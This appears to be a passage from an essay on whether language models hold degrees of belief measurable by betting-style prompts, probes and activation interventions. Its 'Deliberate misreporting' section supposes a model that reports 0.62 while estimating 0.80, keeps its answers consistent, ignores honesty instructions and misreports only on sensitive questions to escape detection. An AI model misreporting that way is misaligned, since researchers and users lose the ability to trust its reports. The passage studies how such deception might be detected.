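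Researchers can tell belief from acceptance by varying the evidence and the stakes separately. A price that changes with the results of lander tests but not with the size of the payoff looks like a belief. If the price falls when the prompt raises the penalty for mistakes, it looks more like acceptance, though the model may only have become more cautious about betting. The evidence so far is mixed. Wang and colleagues found steady confidence in the stronger models they tested, but the probabilities given by the small models in the payoff experiment shifted.

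### Bets with nothing to win

A bet is supposed to reveal a belief because the bettor wants to win. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a model can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could, so they consider bets and scoring rules ineffective for models. Yamin and colleagues also doubt that researchers can give a model a credible incentive.

A defender of market-style prompts can reply that an instruction replaces the desire. The template includes an instruction to seek the highest average gain, and a model that follows it will choose as if it wanted that gain. Strong models can do this, as GPT-5.6 Terra's switch points showed.

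This reply explains why the price should follow from the estimate, but not why the estimate should be honest. Unlike a real payment, which can outweigh a motive to misreport, a fictional payment can't outweigh a habit that comes from training. Suppose a model has learned to move every probability a fifth of the way toward 0.5 before writing it, so that 0.65 becomes 0.62. It can then correctly calculate its best price from 0.62 and still give the wrong answer. Instructions also can't make a weak model work out the payoffs properly. A reward during training is closer to a real incentive because it has lasting effects on the model, but it can change the estimate along with the report.

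#### The monk without preferences

Philosophers have more basic objections to de Finetti's definition of belief in terms of betting. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), imagine a Zen monk who has degrees of belief but no preferences, and so no reason to choose one side of a bet over the other. If beliefs were betting prices, he would have no beliefs. If bets only measure beliefs, then a belief is something other than a bet and still needs its own account. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that degree of belief is a basic concept, which we understand through its role in the theory of rational belief and decision.

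A model that wants nothing would be like a monk who doesn't care about money. It could still have estimates, so the missing incentive doesn't show that it has no beliefs. The monk could also work out what a profit-seeking trader with his information would pay, but whoever asked him would have to trust his answer, just as if they had asked for a probability.

#### When the offer changes the belief

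Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, point out that whether a person accepts a bet depends on what she believes once someone offers it, which may differ from what she believed before. Suppose she thinks a Moon walk is 62 percent likely, and then a space engineer offers to sell her a YES contract at 0.40. She may suspect that he knows of a delay, lower her estimate to 35 percent and refuse. Her refusal would wrongly suggest that her estimate was below 40 percent before the offer. Placing a bet can also affect whether the assertion is true, since someone who stakes a month's salary on sleeping well tonight is probably less likely to sleep well.

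A quoted price or a payoff can interfere with a model's estimate in the first way. But a person has an opinion before anyone offers her a bet, while a model produces an answer only in response to some input. A researcher can compare the model's answers to a market prompt and a plain question, but can't observe what it would estimate with no prompt.

### The model, the session or the trader

If 0.62 is a belief, something must hold it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" (a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs) to virtual entities tied to individual conversations, rather than to the trained model. As Beckmann and Butlin summarize his reasons, the model is an abstract mathematical function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. The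 hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may pass through data centres in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that nothing capable of holding a belief persists through a conversation with a model. In his view, the written transcript is the main link between one step and the next, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward information it computed about earlier tokens, which creates further links between steps. After 100 tokens, Llama 3 70B predicts the next one using 64,000 of these links, each carrying 128 numbers. They think this makes a single conversation a better candidate for holding beliefs than Birch allows, though they also take seriously the view that beliefs belong to the persona the model adopts.

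Whether the belief belongs to the trained model or to each session affects how to interpret an average, such as the mean of 0.67 from five runs of the Moon prompt in the earlier example. If the trained model holds the belief, the runs are five noisy measurements of one estimate. If each session holds its own, they are five different opinions, and no session holds the opinion 0.67. The earlier experiment with saved reasoning suggests that both descriptions are partly right, since about half of the variation came from differences in the saved reasoning.

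#### The trader as a separate believer

Keeling and Street compare role-play by models with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a subservient bard. Attributing beliefs to the queen and the bard helps predict the game, but the two players' minds explain everything that happens more simply, so the characters don't have minds. Keeling and Street argue that in conversations with language models, by contrast, a character with its own beliefs can plausibly emerge from the exchange between user and model, even if several models produce its replies.

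For the Moon trader, the simplest check is to change the character. If the prompt describes a gloomy trader who expects every space mission to fail, and the price drops to 0.30, that price reflects the trader's pessimism and isn't evidence of what the model would otherwise estimate. The trader in the template has an aim but no opinions about space. If its price matches the plain answer, there is no need to attribute a separate belief to the trader. But the plain answer may also come from a character, since companies train their models to play a helpful assistant by default.

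### Deliberate misreporting

Suppose a model estimates the probability of the Moon assertion at 0.80 but reports 0.62. More questions won't necessarily expose the misreport, because the model can keep its answers consistent with 0.62 by pricing the NO contract at 0.38 and buying YES only below 0.62. An instruction to be honest doesn't solve the problem either, since a model that misreports can ignore it.

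The decision tests of Yamin and colleagues can catch a model that reports the same number for different estimates but acts on the difference. But a model would pass if it changed every estimate by a fixed rule that kept different estimates distinct and in the same order, for example by always reporting 0.80 as 0.62 and 0.50 as 0.40. Its decisions would still rise with the reported number and would add no information about its estimate beyond what the report already gives.

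Outcomes could reveal the shift, because 80 percent of the assertions priced at 0.62 would come true. But an honest but underconfident model would have the same record, so the researcher could correct the numbers without learning why they were wrong. A model that misreports only on a few sensitive subjects could be very well calibrated on everything else, and if the questions on those subjects resolve far in the future, the researcher has no outcomes to compare with the estimates.

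### Evidence from inside the model

A model's activations offer evidence that doesn't depend on what it writes. The usual tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train on the model's activations for sentences labelled true or false, and can then apply to the activations for a new sentence. If a probe classifies an assertion as true with high confidence but the model gives it a probability of 0.10, the researcher has a reason to investigate.

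Such a mismatch can occur without misreporting, because a probe learns whatever separates the labelled sentences, which could be truth, wide acceptance or ease of checking online. Nobody can label the Moon assertion yet, so a probe trained on settled facts has to generalize to an open question. A probe score of 0.80 is the probability the probe assigns to the label "true", not the model's degree of belief, and the model may contain nothing that corresponds to 80 percent.

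Researchers also disagree about what probes have found. Friedman and Duede review evidence that large models represent truth along a single direction in their activations, and evidence for two directions, one of which depends on whether the sentence is negated. They argue that current probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. Keeling and Street add that even a successful probe might be detecting something like a desire that happens to correlate with truth. Outsiders usually can't apply probes to commercial models because the companies don't share the activations.

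Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. In one experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, researchers altered a pattern that seemed to represent "true" so that it represented "false", then checked whether the model became worse at judging statements. If its judgments became systematically worse, the model was probably using the pattern. A similar test for the Moon contract would shift the pattern toward "false". If the plain probability, the YES price and the model's purchases all fall while the NO price rises, they probably depend on a common representation. If only the plain probability falls, the market price must depend on something else.
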